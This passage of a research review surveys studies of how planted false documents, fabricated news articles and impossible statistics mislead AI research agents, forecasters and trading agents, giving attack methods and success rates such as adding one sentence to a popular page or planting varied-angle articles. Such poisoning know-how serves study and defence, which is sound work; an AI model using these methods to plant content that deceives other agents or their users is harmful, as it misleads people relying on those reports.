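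The agents were more easily misled on some subjects than others. Among exposed runs, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance service, depending on the agent, but only 0% to 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. These percentages come from small numbers of runs. The researchers suspect that the models treat unknown cryptocurrencies more cautiously.

After a draft of the study became public, the moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said that people were already planting such content there, and they changed their rules. The researchers responded with a second experiment, using a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements. Exposure fell to 21.5%, but 10% of the reports still named a compound that does not exist.

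A seller may therefore promote a product more effectively by adding one sentence to a popular page than by building a new website. An agent can also cite the same page to ten users, who may then mistake their matching reports for independent confirmation. Commercial agents differ in how much they depend on such pages. Gemini Deep Research cited 623 of them in answering the 176 questions, while OpenAI Deep Research cited three.

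### Early evidence changes later searches

A false document can also affect a report by changing what the agent looks for. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 25 questions and an open agent called GPT Researcher. For each question, they wrote five documents that together supported one false account. These competed with genuine pages for a limited number of places in the search results.

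In one example, the agent was researching the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and that "sonofusion", which tries to produce fusion with sound waves, was taking over. The agent made sonofusion one of its research topics, and its searches on it returned more of the planted documents. About 77% of its sub-questions reflected the false account.

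Pan and colleagues measure the damage by extracting 30 claims from each report and having a language model mark those that match the planted documents. They give more weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the whole subject (8) than to single facts (4), with three other kinds in between:

Damage = weight of the matching claims / weight of all claims

With five documents, the average was 26.4%, or about eight claims in 30 if all had equal weight. The researchers chose the weights themselves and have not tested them against what human readers take away from a report. Reports that forecast trends were affected most (35.1%) and those that compare methods were affected least (14.2%), perhaps because a comparison forces the agent to consider each alternative.

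Pan and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the planted documents themselves or from the change of plan. They took the lists of sub-questions from runs with one planted document and runs with five, kept each list fixed, and varied how many planted documents the agent could find while working through it.

| List of sub-questions | One document available | Five documents available |
|---|---|---|
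| From runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| From runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

The agent's choice of what to look up mattered more than the amount of false material available. Under the first list, five documents did no more damage than one, because they answered questions the agent wasn't asking. Even one document did more damage under the second list than five did under the first.

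This may also help explain why extra documents mattered in FORGE but hardly at all in MisKnow-Agent. One document was enough in MisKnow-Agent because each stated the whole false conclusion, whereas each FORGE document made only part of the case, and the agent had to receive several before it changed its plan.

With three planted documents, damage stayed between 13% and 16% however many rounds of research the agent did. But the false material became harder to notice with more rounds. It appeared as a slanted presentation of the subject in short investigations, but after several rounds the agent had turned it into what looked like ordinary facts.

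Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in 3,520 runs of research agents that compared products. They introduced an invented standard for judging the products but did not tell the agents to favour any product. The agents then searched for how each product performed on this standard, and 16–28% of their reports ranked first the product that the researchers were trying to promote. The same number of ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect. Tobacco companies had similarly tried to change the question being asked when they supported research on asbestos.

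### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, false documents reached the agent more easily than they would on the open web. Gemini Deep Research received its documents directly, so the experiment did not test whether it would have found them. MisKnow-Agent's documents were written for the exact research task, which an outsider would have to guess. FORGE made documents compete on relevance but ignored the reputation of websites and search engines' spam filters, so Pan and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit. WARP used pages that real searches had returned, but it assumed moderators would leave the added sentence in place.

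The choice of falsehoods also made deception easier. A chatbot that looks into the bombing of a Ukrainian monastery can find reports of who really shelled it, but an agent that looks into an invented software command or restaurant will find nobody denying that it exists, because nobody else has heard of it. Many of the experiments therefore created their own data voids, so their results are a better guide to obscure topics than to major news. This may be one reason the adoption rate in MisKnow-Agent was so much higher than the failure rate in NPR's audit.

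Some of the models tested were also much weaker than the best available in late 2026. WARP used GPT-4o mini, and FORGE used GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. Stronger models might be harder to mislead, although the more capable models in MisKnow-Agent had no consistent advantage.

Nobody has planted a false document on the web and traced it through to a commercial agent's report. Luo and colleagues found no such test in their review of 34 studies of attacks on search and research agents and defences against them. Researchers have a good reason to avoid this, since people would find the false pages too. The companies that make the agents could run such tests privately by adding false documents to their own search results.

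Finally, the experiments measure what happens when someone has already planted a document on the right topic. Suppose someone has done this for one research question in 500, and agents retrieve the document 90% of the time and adopt its conclusion in 60% of those cases. Only about one report in 900 would be wrong for this reason, but a user who asked about a company that someone had planted a document to discredit would have a 54% chance of getting a false report.

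## How far can a fabricated article move an AI forecast?

A forecast is a single number, so experimenters can measure a false article's effect on it more precisely than its damage to a long report. Lu and Zhang tested three forecasters built on small open models, using 500 settled prediction-platform questions from ForecastBench. A language model wrote news articles supporting one answer to each question, and Lu and Zhang added these to their archive of 17.4 million genuine articles.

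One fabricated article arguing for Yes moved 56% of one forecaster's probabilities from below 0.5 to above it. That share was 70% with three articles, 74% with five and 89% with ten. The forecaster's average probability rose by 0.13 with one article, 0.22 with five and 0.27 with ten. With five articles, the shares for the other two forecasters were 76% and 77%.

### How much of the shift came from the false claims

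Five balanced articles also pushed 30% of the first forecaster's low probabilities above 0.5, so the slant of the fabricated articles accounts for only about 44 of the 74 percentage points. After subtracting the effect of the balanced articles, the average shift in probability was 0.18. Across all three forecasters, and including articles that argued for No, this average ranged from 0.13 to 0.23. Lu and Zhang tested balanced articles only in sets of five, so the 56% result for a single fabricated article has no matching control.

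The placebo had such a large effect because these forecasters raised their probabilities after almost any coverage. Their forecasts averaged 0.20 with no articles and 0.46 with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Even before the attack, the best forecaster's Brier score was 0.184, worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by answering 15% to every question. Five articles arguing against each of its clean forecasts worsened its score to 0.372.

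The Tether forecast had one of the largest shifts in the study. One of the five articles fabricated for it reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy and that its reserves had fallen from over $20 billion to $10 billion. It quoted an analyst called "Jane Doe" at "XYZ Investment Bank". The forecaster kept all five articles and moved from 0.15 to 0.95. A human reader would probably have noticed the analyst's name, but the forecaster reasoned from bullet points that may have left it out. A forecast of 0.95 would have been sensible if Tether really had filed for bankruptcy, so the forecaster's mistake was believing the report.

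The same model also wrote the balanced articles, and the one about Tether reported subpoenas from two regulators and an earlier shortfall of nearly $1 billion. Such bad news would itself raise the forecast probability of insolvency, so the net figures may understate the effect of fabrication.

### What frontier models do with the article

Zhang and Stadie tested five much more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. They asked 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. Their fabricated articles were less blunt than the one about Tether. Articles about shares reported an invented event but gave no price or forecast, and articles for prediction markets could not state the outcome.

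Zhang and Stadie measured how models respond once they have the fabricated article by placing it first among the five passages that a simple forecaster read. Among forecasts that had pointed the opposite way, the article reversed 82% on stocks and 74% on prediction markets. On stocks, the rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On prediction markets, all four models fell between 73% and 77%.

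One stock question was how Disney's shares would move over the five days after 26 June 2026. The rebuilt Grok system first predicted a rise of 1.4%, and one of its eight forecasts cited revenue growth and a record opening for *Toy Story 5*. After its search returned a fabricated report that a regulator had fined Disney $2.5 billion, it predicted a fall of 2.4%. Seven of the eight forecasts had predicted a rise before the fabricated report, and seven predicted a fall after it.

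Some forecasts would have changed sides even without a false article. When Zhang and Stadie reran the stock questions without one, 17% of the opposing forecasts reversed, partly because many were close to zero. On prediction markets, 5% reversed when the article was in the archive but the forecaster had not retrieved it. Subtracting these rates leaves an effect of about 65 percentage points on stocks and 69 on prediction markets.

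Forecasts close to zero are also easy to reverse, which might make the article look more powerful than it is. Zhang and Stadie therefore looked separately at 83 stock questions on which the clean forecast was large enough for a trader to act on. One fabricated article still reversed 76% of those forecasts.

A genuine article in the same position had much less effect. It changed 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for the fabricated article, and 17% of prediction-market decisions, compared with 52%. (A stock decision is a forecast that the price will rise, fall or move too little to act on.) But the genuine articles were not written to settle the question. The comparison shows that most of the fabricated article's effect came from its invented claim, and a true report of a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have moved the forecast just as far.

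### Why wider search finds more fabricated articles

On 60 stock questions, a forecaster that searched once retrieved the fabricated article in 17% of runs, compared with 88% for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and 90% for the rebuilt Grok system. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents can each run six searches. If each agent had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, at least one would find it 84% of the time.

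Genuine news can keep a forecaster from retrieving the fabricated article. The archives held many genuine reports relevant to questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, and the simple forecaster retrieved the fabricated article for only 5% of these questions. When Zhang and Stadie gave the article to the model directly, it reversed 88% of opposing forecasts. The size of an archive gives less protection. Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles from an archive thousands of times larger, because few genuine articles matched the questions as closely.

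When the systems did their own searching, Zhang and Stadie found the following:

| Questions | Single search: exposure | Single search: reversal | AIA Forecaster: exposure | AIA Forecaster: reversal | Grok system: exposure | Grok system: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
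| Economy | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

On stocks, the single-search forecaster and the AIA Forecaster have the same reversal rate for different reasons. The overall rate combines runs that retrieved the article with runs that did not:

Overall reversal = exposure × reversal if retrieved + (1 − exposure) × reversal if not retrieved

Across all 183 stock questions, the single-search forecaster retrieved the article 15% of the time. It reversed 76% of opposing forecasts when it retrieved the article and 20% when it didn't. The overall reversal rate is therefore 0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20, or about 28%, only eight percentage points above the 20% that would have reversed anyway. The AIA Forecaster nearly always retrieves the article, so most of its reversals are due to the article.

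### Why combining agents helps only partly

The AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that opposed the fabricated article when it appeared in every agent's first search results, while a single forecaster using the same models reversed 80%. Most of this difference came from the agents reading more. The article was one of about 22 passages for each agent and one of five for the single forecaster. It changed 39% of the agents' decisions and 60% of the single forecaster's. Averaging the ten agents lowered their rate only to 34%, because they had all read the same false report.

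The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of system. Zhang and Stadie swapped the models inside each system and again put the article in front of them:

| System | Reversal with Gemini, GPT and GLM | Reversal with Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 97% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 96% |
| Grok system | 60% | 93% |

Reading more passages helps only if the model weighs the new report against the others. Grok 4.20 followed the report almost regardless of what else it had read. This may be true only of stocks. On prediction markets, Grok 4.20 was no easier to mislead than other models, and the Grok system's reversal rates were 11 to 18 percentage points lower than the single forecaster's.

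The Grok system reversed only 41% of opposing stock forecasts when it did its own searching, so multiplying the 90% exposure rate by the 93% reversal rate would overstate the effect. Each run averages eight forecasts and counts as exposed if even one of them used the article, so the other seven can outweigh it. In the test that produced the 93% figure, all eight started with the article. On political questions the two tests gave similar results, 74% and 77%, perhaps because most of the eight searches found the article.

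### Which questions are easiest to move

Sports forecasts were the hardest to reverse. When a single forecaster was given the article, 51% of opposing sports forecasts reversed, compared with 83% on the economy and 88% on politics. This may be because a team's long record of results limits how much one report can change its chances, while a political question may depend on one person's decision. Zhang and Stadie did not test this explanation.

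Forecasts about the near future were easier to move. Zhang and Stadie asked about the same 37 shares over seven days and over 30 days, again giving the models the article directly. The reversal rate fell from 72% at seven days to 54% at 30 days for a single forecaster, from 53% to 38% for the AIA Forecaster, and from 95% to 39% for the Grok system. A sudden fine can dominate a week's trading, but over a month other events have more time to affect the price.

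Lu and Zhang's results fit this pattern. Five articles reversed 74% of eligible forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but 58% on Metaculus questions, which had longer horizons and more detailed rules for settling the answer.

### Do more articles have more effect?

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the number of fabricated articles matters. In Lu and Zhang's study, going from one article to ten raised reversal from 56% to 89%. In Zhang and Stadie's, going from one article to eight reworded copies raised exposure only from 21% to 28% and left overall reversal almost unchanged, at 28% and 29%.

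The effect of extra articles depends partly on what they contain. Reworded copies match the same searches, so a search that misses one will usually miss the others. When Zhang and Stadie instead added four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles, exposure rose from 25% to 59%. Overall reversal rose from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions, this increase could be due to chance. Lu and Zhang's articles also took different angles.

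Their forecasters also had room for up to ten articles, while Zhang and Stadie's simple forecaster read five passages. Because the small models raised their probabilities after almost any coverage, some of the increase from one article to ten may come from the amount of coverage rather than its content.

Once a frontier model had read one fabricated article, reading more made little difference. Three articles reversed 76% of the confident opposing forecasts, the same share as one. Extra articles can still help a deceiver get past the search step, and they can sway a small model.

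The share of fabricated articles among those a forecaster keeps may matter more than their number. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters kept at most five articles, all highly relevant, and had instructions to treat single-source reports sceptically. On average, 3.7 of the articles it kept were fabricated. A more permissive version kept up to ten, of which 4.1 were fabricated on average, so the stricter filter had removed mostly genuine articles. The stricter forecaster was more accurate on clean news, but fabricated articles moved its forecasts further, by 0.22 net of the placebo, compared with 0.18 for the permissive version.

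Lu and Zhang also found an average shift of 0.26 when a fabricated article ranked first in the search results and 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower. Rank may not be the whole cause, because a fabricated article is more likely to rank first when there is little genuine coverage, and the forecaster then has less evidence against it.

### What may inflate the results

Both teams added their articles directly to frozen archives, whereas a real deceiver would have to wait for a news service to collect the article, which might not happen. Zhang and Stadie's archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and their versions of the two leading systems lacked the companies' own web search and ranking. Stadie helped build the original AIA Forecaster, but even a faithful copy may find a planted article more often in a small archive than on the open web.

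The choice of articles also favoured the deceiver. Zhang and Stadie used an article about a share only if it had moved a separate test model in the intended direction, so the 82% excludes articles that failed this test. They also checked that no real report of the event existed, so a forecaster could find no denial, as in many of the tests on research agents.

Other choices made deception harder. Nobody revised an article after seeing how the forecasters responded, and the stock articles left the model to work out what the event meant for the price. Stating that conclusion outright raised the share of changed stock decisions by a further seven percentage points.

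### What happens when an agent trades on the news

Trading agents turn what they read into a decision to buy, sell or hold. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares, mostly by an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. False information changed 62% of the agent's decisions on average, and none changed in 150 re-runs without it. Some of the false items also included instructions about which evidence to use, so the 62% does not measure the effect of false evidence alone.

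The effect of false information depended on what the trading agent already planned to do. Invented price indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy and its real price data supported buying. A false report that the chief executive had been arrested changed the decision for all 15 shares. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the effect of a strong false report, but those headlines were general market news and none contradicted it. Larger models were only somewhat more resistant. On a selection of the strongest items, false information changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's.

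Other trading agents changed far fewer decisions. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks in early 2026. When one in ten news articles was fabricated, the agents switched to the deceiver's side in about 20% of the decisions where they could. When eight in ten were fabricated, the rate rose only to 31%.

A Bitcoin agent showed the widest gap between retrieving misinformation and acting on it. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that misinformation made up 69% of what the agent retrieved over 60 days but changed only 16 of its 60 decisions. Another method of generating false news reached 73% of retrieved items and changed nine decisions, though some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Liu and colleagues' method also altered the agent's own instructions, and without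 those alterations the method changed 14 decisions.

Several differences could explain why so much misinformation had so little effect. Liu and colleagues mostly made small changes to genuine news, which is a weaker form of deception than inventing an event. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing stock forecasts, while an invented article reversed 74%. The altered Bitcoin news also did not all point in the same direction, and the agent could compare it with price data and its own memory.

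*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of agents trading Apple shares for one month. False posts did little harm when they were randomly positive or negative. When all of them were negative, the team's return fell by 0.6 percentage points if false posts made up 15% of what it read, and by 3.2 points at 30%. A single agent's return fell by more than five points even at 15%. Teams with separate coordinators for good and bad news saw returns fall by at most 1.3 points, whatever the share of false posts.

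Teams do not always give this protection. Wang and Saxena found that false information changed 9% of decisions when several analysts reported to one trader, but 74% when agents debated each other. In Na and colleagues' study, a majority vote among three analysts running GPT-4.1 models almost eliminated the effect of false news that favoured selling. The vote failed on 44% of the available days when the false news favoured buying, because one honest analyst often already wanted to buy and the misled analyst's vote created a majority.

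A changed decision does not necessarily lose money. In Na and colleagues' study, the typical decision changed by false news made no difference to the portfolio's final value. But a continuing campaign of false good news reduced the teams' returns by 3 to 12 percentage points over the quarter. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-month simulation in which an agent free to choose its own steps earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with fabricated news. An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.8% with fabricated news and spread its money more widely. False stories still influenced that agent's decisions, so Yan and colleagues credit its structure for the result.

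False news can raise an agent's profits by chance. Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin agent earned 23.5% with clean news and between 40% and 53% when three other methods supplied the misinformation. When Wang and Saxena fed an agent false good news about six stocks for two months, it ended an average of $1,309 better off per stock on a starting balance of $10,000. The chipmaker Micron accounted for more than 60% of the total gain.

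## Why do models rely on sources they have reason to doubt?

A model may rely on a fabricated article because it cannot tell that the article is false, because it does not act on its doubts, or because it trusts writing that reads like good journalism or research. These explanations call for different remedies. A better search tool would help a model that cannot check a claim, but not one that notices a problem and still relies on the article.

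### Can models tell that an article is false?

Zhang and Stadie took 195 sets of five news passages from their forecasting experiment, each with one fabricated article and four genuine passages. They showed the passages one at a time to four models, gave the date of the forecast, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models could not search for more information.

| Model | Fabricated articles called false | Genuine passages called false |
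|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

On average, the models called 98% of the fabricated passages false, but they also called 46% of the true ones false. Both rates matter, because a model that called every passage false would catch every fabrication. One passage in five was fabricated, and at these average rates only about 35% of the passages a model called false would be fabrications. If one article in 1,000 were fabricated, that share would fall to about 0.2%. The events were too recent for the models to know about, so a surprising true story looked much like an invented one.

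The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so they had some information for telling false news from genuine news. But they only had to pick the most suspicious passage, not decide whether it was suspicious enough to reject. Nobody can tell a working forecaster how many of its articles are fabricated. The false passage was also the only one written to influence the forecast, which may have made it stand out.

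The models seem to have recognised invented stories by how the text read. When asked the same question, three of them flagged nearly all invented articles, but only 35% of genuine articles in which Zhang and Stadie had changed one fact. They flagged 34% of untouched genuine passages, so the false fact made almost no difference.

A search engine lets a model check claims against other sources. The five search-equipped checkers in the MisKnow-Agent experiment could look up whether a software command existed, whereas Zhang and Stadie's models could not look up whether a regulator had issued a fine. The checkers have a perfect record by design, because Zhu and colleagues sent any document that a checker accepted back for rewriting. That record also does not show how often the checkers would reject a genuine document.

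Failing to detect falsehoods may explain much of how forecasters respond to breaking news, but it doesn't explain why three of these checkers often adopted the same false conclusions when working as research agents.

### Noticing a flaw and using the number anyway

A reader can detect some false claims by arithmetic, without searching. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used such claims to test whether models act on the flaws they can detect. They ran more than a million trials with six models, all older than the best models of late 2026.

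In one scenario, an investment team discusses in a group chat what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner says 45%, a bank says 48% and one of the customers says 45%. An analyst says 75%. The model reads the chat and gives its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

Index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

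The other three sources average 46%, so an estimate of 46% scores 0, one of 75% scores 1, and one of 66% scores 20/29, or about 0.69.

The analyst gave the same figure in every version, but described the support for it differently. In the simplest version, the analyst only mentioned having a model. A second version described a sound method, with 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts. A third added a valid 95% confidence interval of 72–78%, and a fourth replaced that interval with an impossibly narrow one of 74.97–75.03%. A sample of 2,400 accounts cannot give an interval much narrower than 73.3–76.7%, and the fourth version's interval would require about eight million accounts. The remaining versions described an unsuitable method in technical language, with or without statistics.

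Two other scenarios had flaws that were harder to spot. An advertising experiment in 14 regions reported a p-value of 0.00003, although its design could not produce one below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. A study of disease prevalence reported a correlation of 0.97, although measurement error should have limited it to about 0.75 at most.

When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. Impossible statistics should have added nothing to the influence of the method description, but they added about 74% as much as valid ones did. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47. Unsuitable methods had little influence, so technical language alone had little effect on the models.

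Pradhan and Goley also asked each model to assess the analyst's claim on its own, as a statistical reviewer. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a review counted as detection only if it named the actual flaw. At least 95% of each model's reviews named the impossible interval. For the correlation, the rate was 75–97% for five models and 20% for GPT-5.4. No model found the flaw in the advertising experiment more than 23% of the time, so the results for that scenario mostly reflect a failure to detect the flaw.

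The disease scenario is the clearest case of models failing to act on a flaw they could detect. Most of the six models could tell that the analyst's correlation was impossible, yet the analyst influenced all six slightly more with it than with a valid one.

In the investment scenario, some models did discount the impossible interval. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight:

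| Model | Sound method, no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

The first three gave the impossible interval almost no weight, as Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader would. Their broader claim that impossible intervals receive the same weight as valid ones is therefore too strong.

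The models' written reasoning shows more directly that they can question a source and still rely on it. In the investment scenario, the three Claude models questioned the analyst's impossible interval in 15–29% of cases, but endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those. In one run, the analyst gave 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval unrealistically precise and added "Something seems off", but settled on 52–55%. Four of the models still had the problem with the reasoning step switched off, so the reasoning did not cause it or fix it.

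### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley then looked for signs of the flaw inside two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) in one scenario and tested them in another, where a probe that had learned only the first scenario's wording would fail. Scores run from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

In the group chat, probes could distinguish a sound method from an unsuitable one, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, but could barely distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, scoring 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's claim alone, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. These two scores are generous, because Pradhan and Goley also counted a probe as successful if it consistently swapped the two labels. Even so, the models represented some information about impossible statistics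 that the probes could no longer find once other sources were present.

Pradhan and Goley ran a second test to find which parts of the text affected the estimate. They scrambled Qwen's internal record of how the analyst presented the claim, then restored it one layer at a time and tracked how the estimate recovered. The pattern was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. Presentation had a large effect when the analyst disagreed with the other sources and almost none when most of them agreed with the analyst. A lone dissenter making a false claim therefore has more influence if the claim is well presented than if it is bare, and this is the situation in which the model most needs to check the claim.

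The probes detect only simple patterns, so they may have missed a subtler signal. The second test also bypassed the model's written reasoning. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn to associate statistics with reliable sources because published statistics are nearly always consistent, so models get little practice finding bad ones. This would explain the results, but they did not test it directly.

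### Do instructions to check the evidence help?

Telling the models to think critically about all the sources had no meaningful effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and then gave them a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment. The table shows the source preference index when the analyst stood alone, averaged over the three scenarios:

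| Model | Impossible statistics: no instruction | Impossible: verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid statistics: no instruction | Valid: verify | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
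| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism rather than better judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this pattern when told to verify the statistics. Its trust fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones.

The checklist results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests, because the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics for every model, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. Opus treated all statistics with more suspicion, but it also got better at telling valid ones from impossible ones. But the checklist is a best case, because whoever wrote it already knew what kinds of flaw to expect. The instruction to verify, which can be written without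 that knowledge, widened the gap substantially only for Opus.

### Conflicting articles and confident forecasts

Forecasters also fail to act on doubts. When Zhang and Stadie gave a single forecaster a fabricated article, 95% of its written explanations cited the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed doubt that it had happened. The model's task was to weigh the evidence, not to verify it.

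In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A model that is unsure whether a report is true will rarely be highly confident in a different forecast, so under this rule its doubt usually doesn't change the final forecast.

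Zhang and Stadie then gave forecasters two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, on 41 questions about share prices. If the articles are equally believable, they should roughly cancel out and leave the forecast where it started. But the share of forecasts too close to zero for a trader to act on fell from 68% with neither article to 31% with both, about the same as with one. The typical forecast was 1.9 times as large with both articles as with neither.

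The models' explanations mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about which way the price would move. The forecasts agreed with the first article 44% of the time, compared with 86% when it appeared alone, so its author could no longer control the direction of the forecast. But a person relying on the forecast would still get a confident answer based on one of the two fabrications.

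### Which cues do models trust?

Lu and Zhang put different publishers' names on the same fabricated articles and found no sign that models gave established news agencies the extra weight a careful reader would. The articles moved the average probability by 0.215 under the names of major news agencies, 0.212 under obscure websites and 0.214 under the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

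In MisKnow-Agent, by contrast, both the standing of the invented institution and the style of the document affected how many reports adopted the false conclusion:

| Feature of the planted documents | Open research agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Institution of high standing | 61% | 54% |
| Institution of medium standing | 58% | 46% |
| Institution of low standing | 46% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61% | 54% |
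| Blog | 53% | 41% |
| News article | 44% | 34% |
| Social media post | 38% | 28% |

Moving the documents from the top of the search results to the bottom changed the open agents' average adoption by less than two percentage points.

The studies may differ partly because Lu and Zhang's small models forecast from bullet points, which may have left out the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang also kept their labels separate from the text, while Zhu and colleagues had a model write each document to suit its institution and style. Some of the effect of style may come from what the documents contained, since a research paper has room for a method, data and results that would not fit in a social media post.

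Pradhan and Goley's results also suggest that content influences models more than a source's name or title does. Calling one of the other sources a senior partner instead of a colleague had no measurable effect, while describing the analyst's method had a large one.

Trusting a paper more than a social media post is usually sensible, but it misled the agents in MisKnow-Agent because the institutions did not exist. The agents could have discovered this with a search.

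### Do models take account of motives?

Cognitive scientists call it vigilance when people adjust their trust in a claim to its source's competence and motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same. In one experiment, four speakers, ranging from a stranger to the listener's romantic partner, recommended a product, a property or a treatment. The speakers also differed in how much they would earn if the listener followed their advice.

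Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational listener who assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to:

Speaker's goal = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A recommendation is good evidence that an option is worth having if it comes from a close friend who earns nothing, but weak evidence if it comes from a stranger on a $1,000 commission, who might recommend even a bad option.

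The judgments of models that answered without a reasoning step had correlations above 0.78 with the rational listener's and above 0.9 with people's. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72 with the rational listener. A high correlation shows that a model ranked the speakers sensibly, but it may still have trusted all of them too much.

The models did far worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products such as a VPN service and a nutritional drink, and asked about the product's quality and the speaker's motives. The correlation with the rational listener fell below 0.2. Every segment was a paid advertisement, so motives probably varied less than in the invented scenarios, which alone would lower the correlation. But further tests showed that other material in the transcripts also lowered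 it by distracting the models from the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives substantially improved the match.

The invented scenarios stated the commission plainly and contained little else. Web articles rarely state what their authors stand to gain, so the model has to check for an incentive before it can assess one.

Pradhan and Goley's group chats fall between these two settings. Some sources disclosed a conflict of interest in passing, such as a bank whose analyst had priced the company's earlier share sale. Disclosure changed the source preference index by 0.018, about one twenty-fifth of the effect of presentation. However, a few disclosures read more like credentials than conflicts. In the disease scenario, for example, an analyst mentioned that the same method had predicted an earlier outbreak.

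### Pressure from users

The user may also try to change a model's mind. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer questions, then had a simulated user push each model towards a wrong answer if it had been right, and towards the right answer if it had been wrong. A vigilant model should give way only when the user is right.

A model that gives way less often is not necessarily a better judge. Basta and colleagues therefore separate a model's readiness to give way from its ability to discriminate, which they calculate as:

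Discrimination = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose one model accepts 80% of correct challenges and 40% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% and 14%. The difference between the two z values is about 1.1 for both models, so they distinguish correct challenges from wrong ones about equally well. The second looks much harder to manipulate only because it is more reluctant to accept any challenge.

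By the same formula, Zhang and Stadie's models scored about 2.1 at separating fabricated from genuine passages. Their judgments were informative, but the models called passages false so readily that they rejected nearly half of the genuine news.

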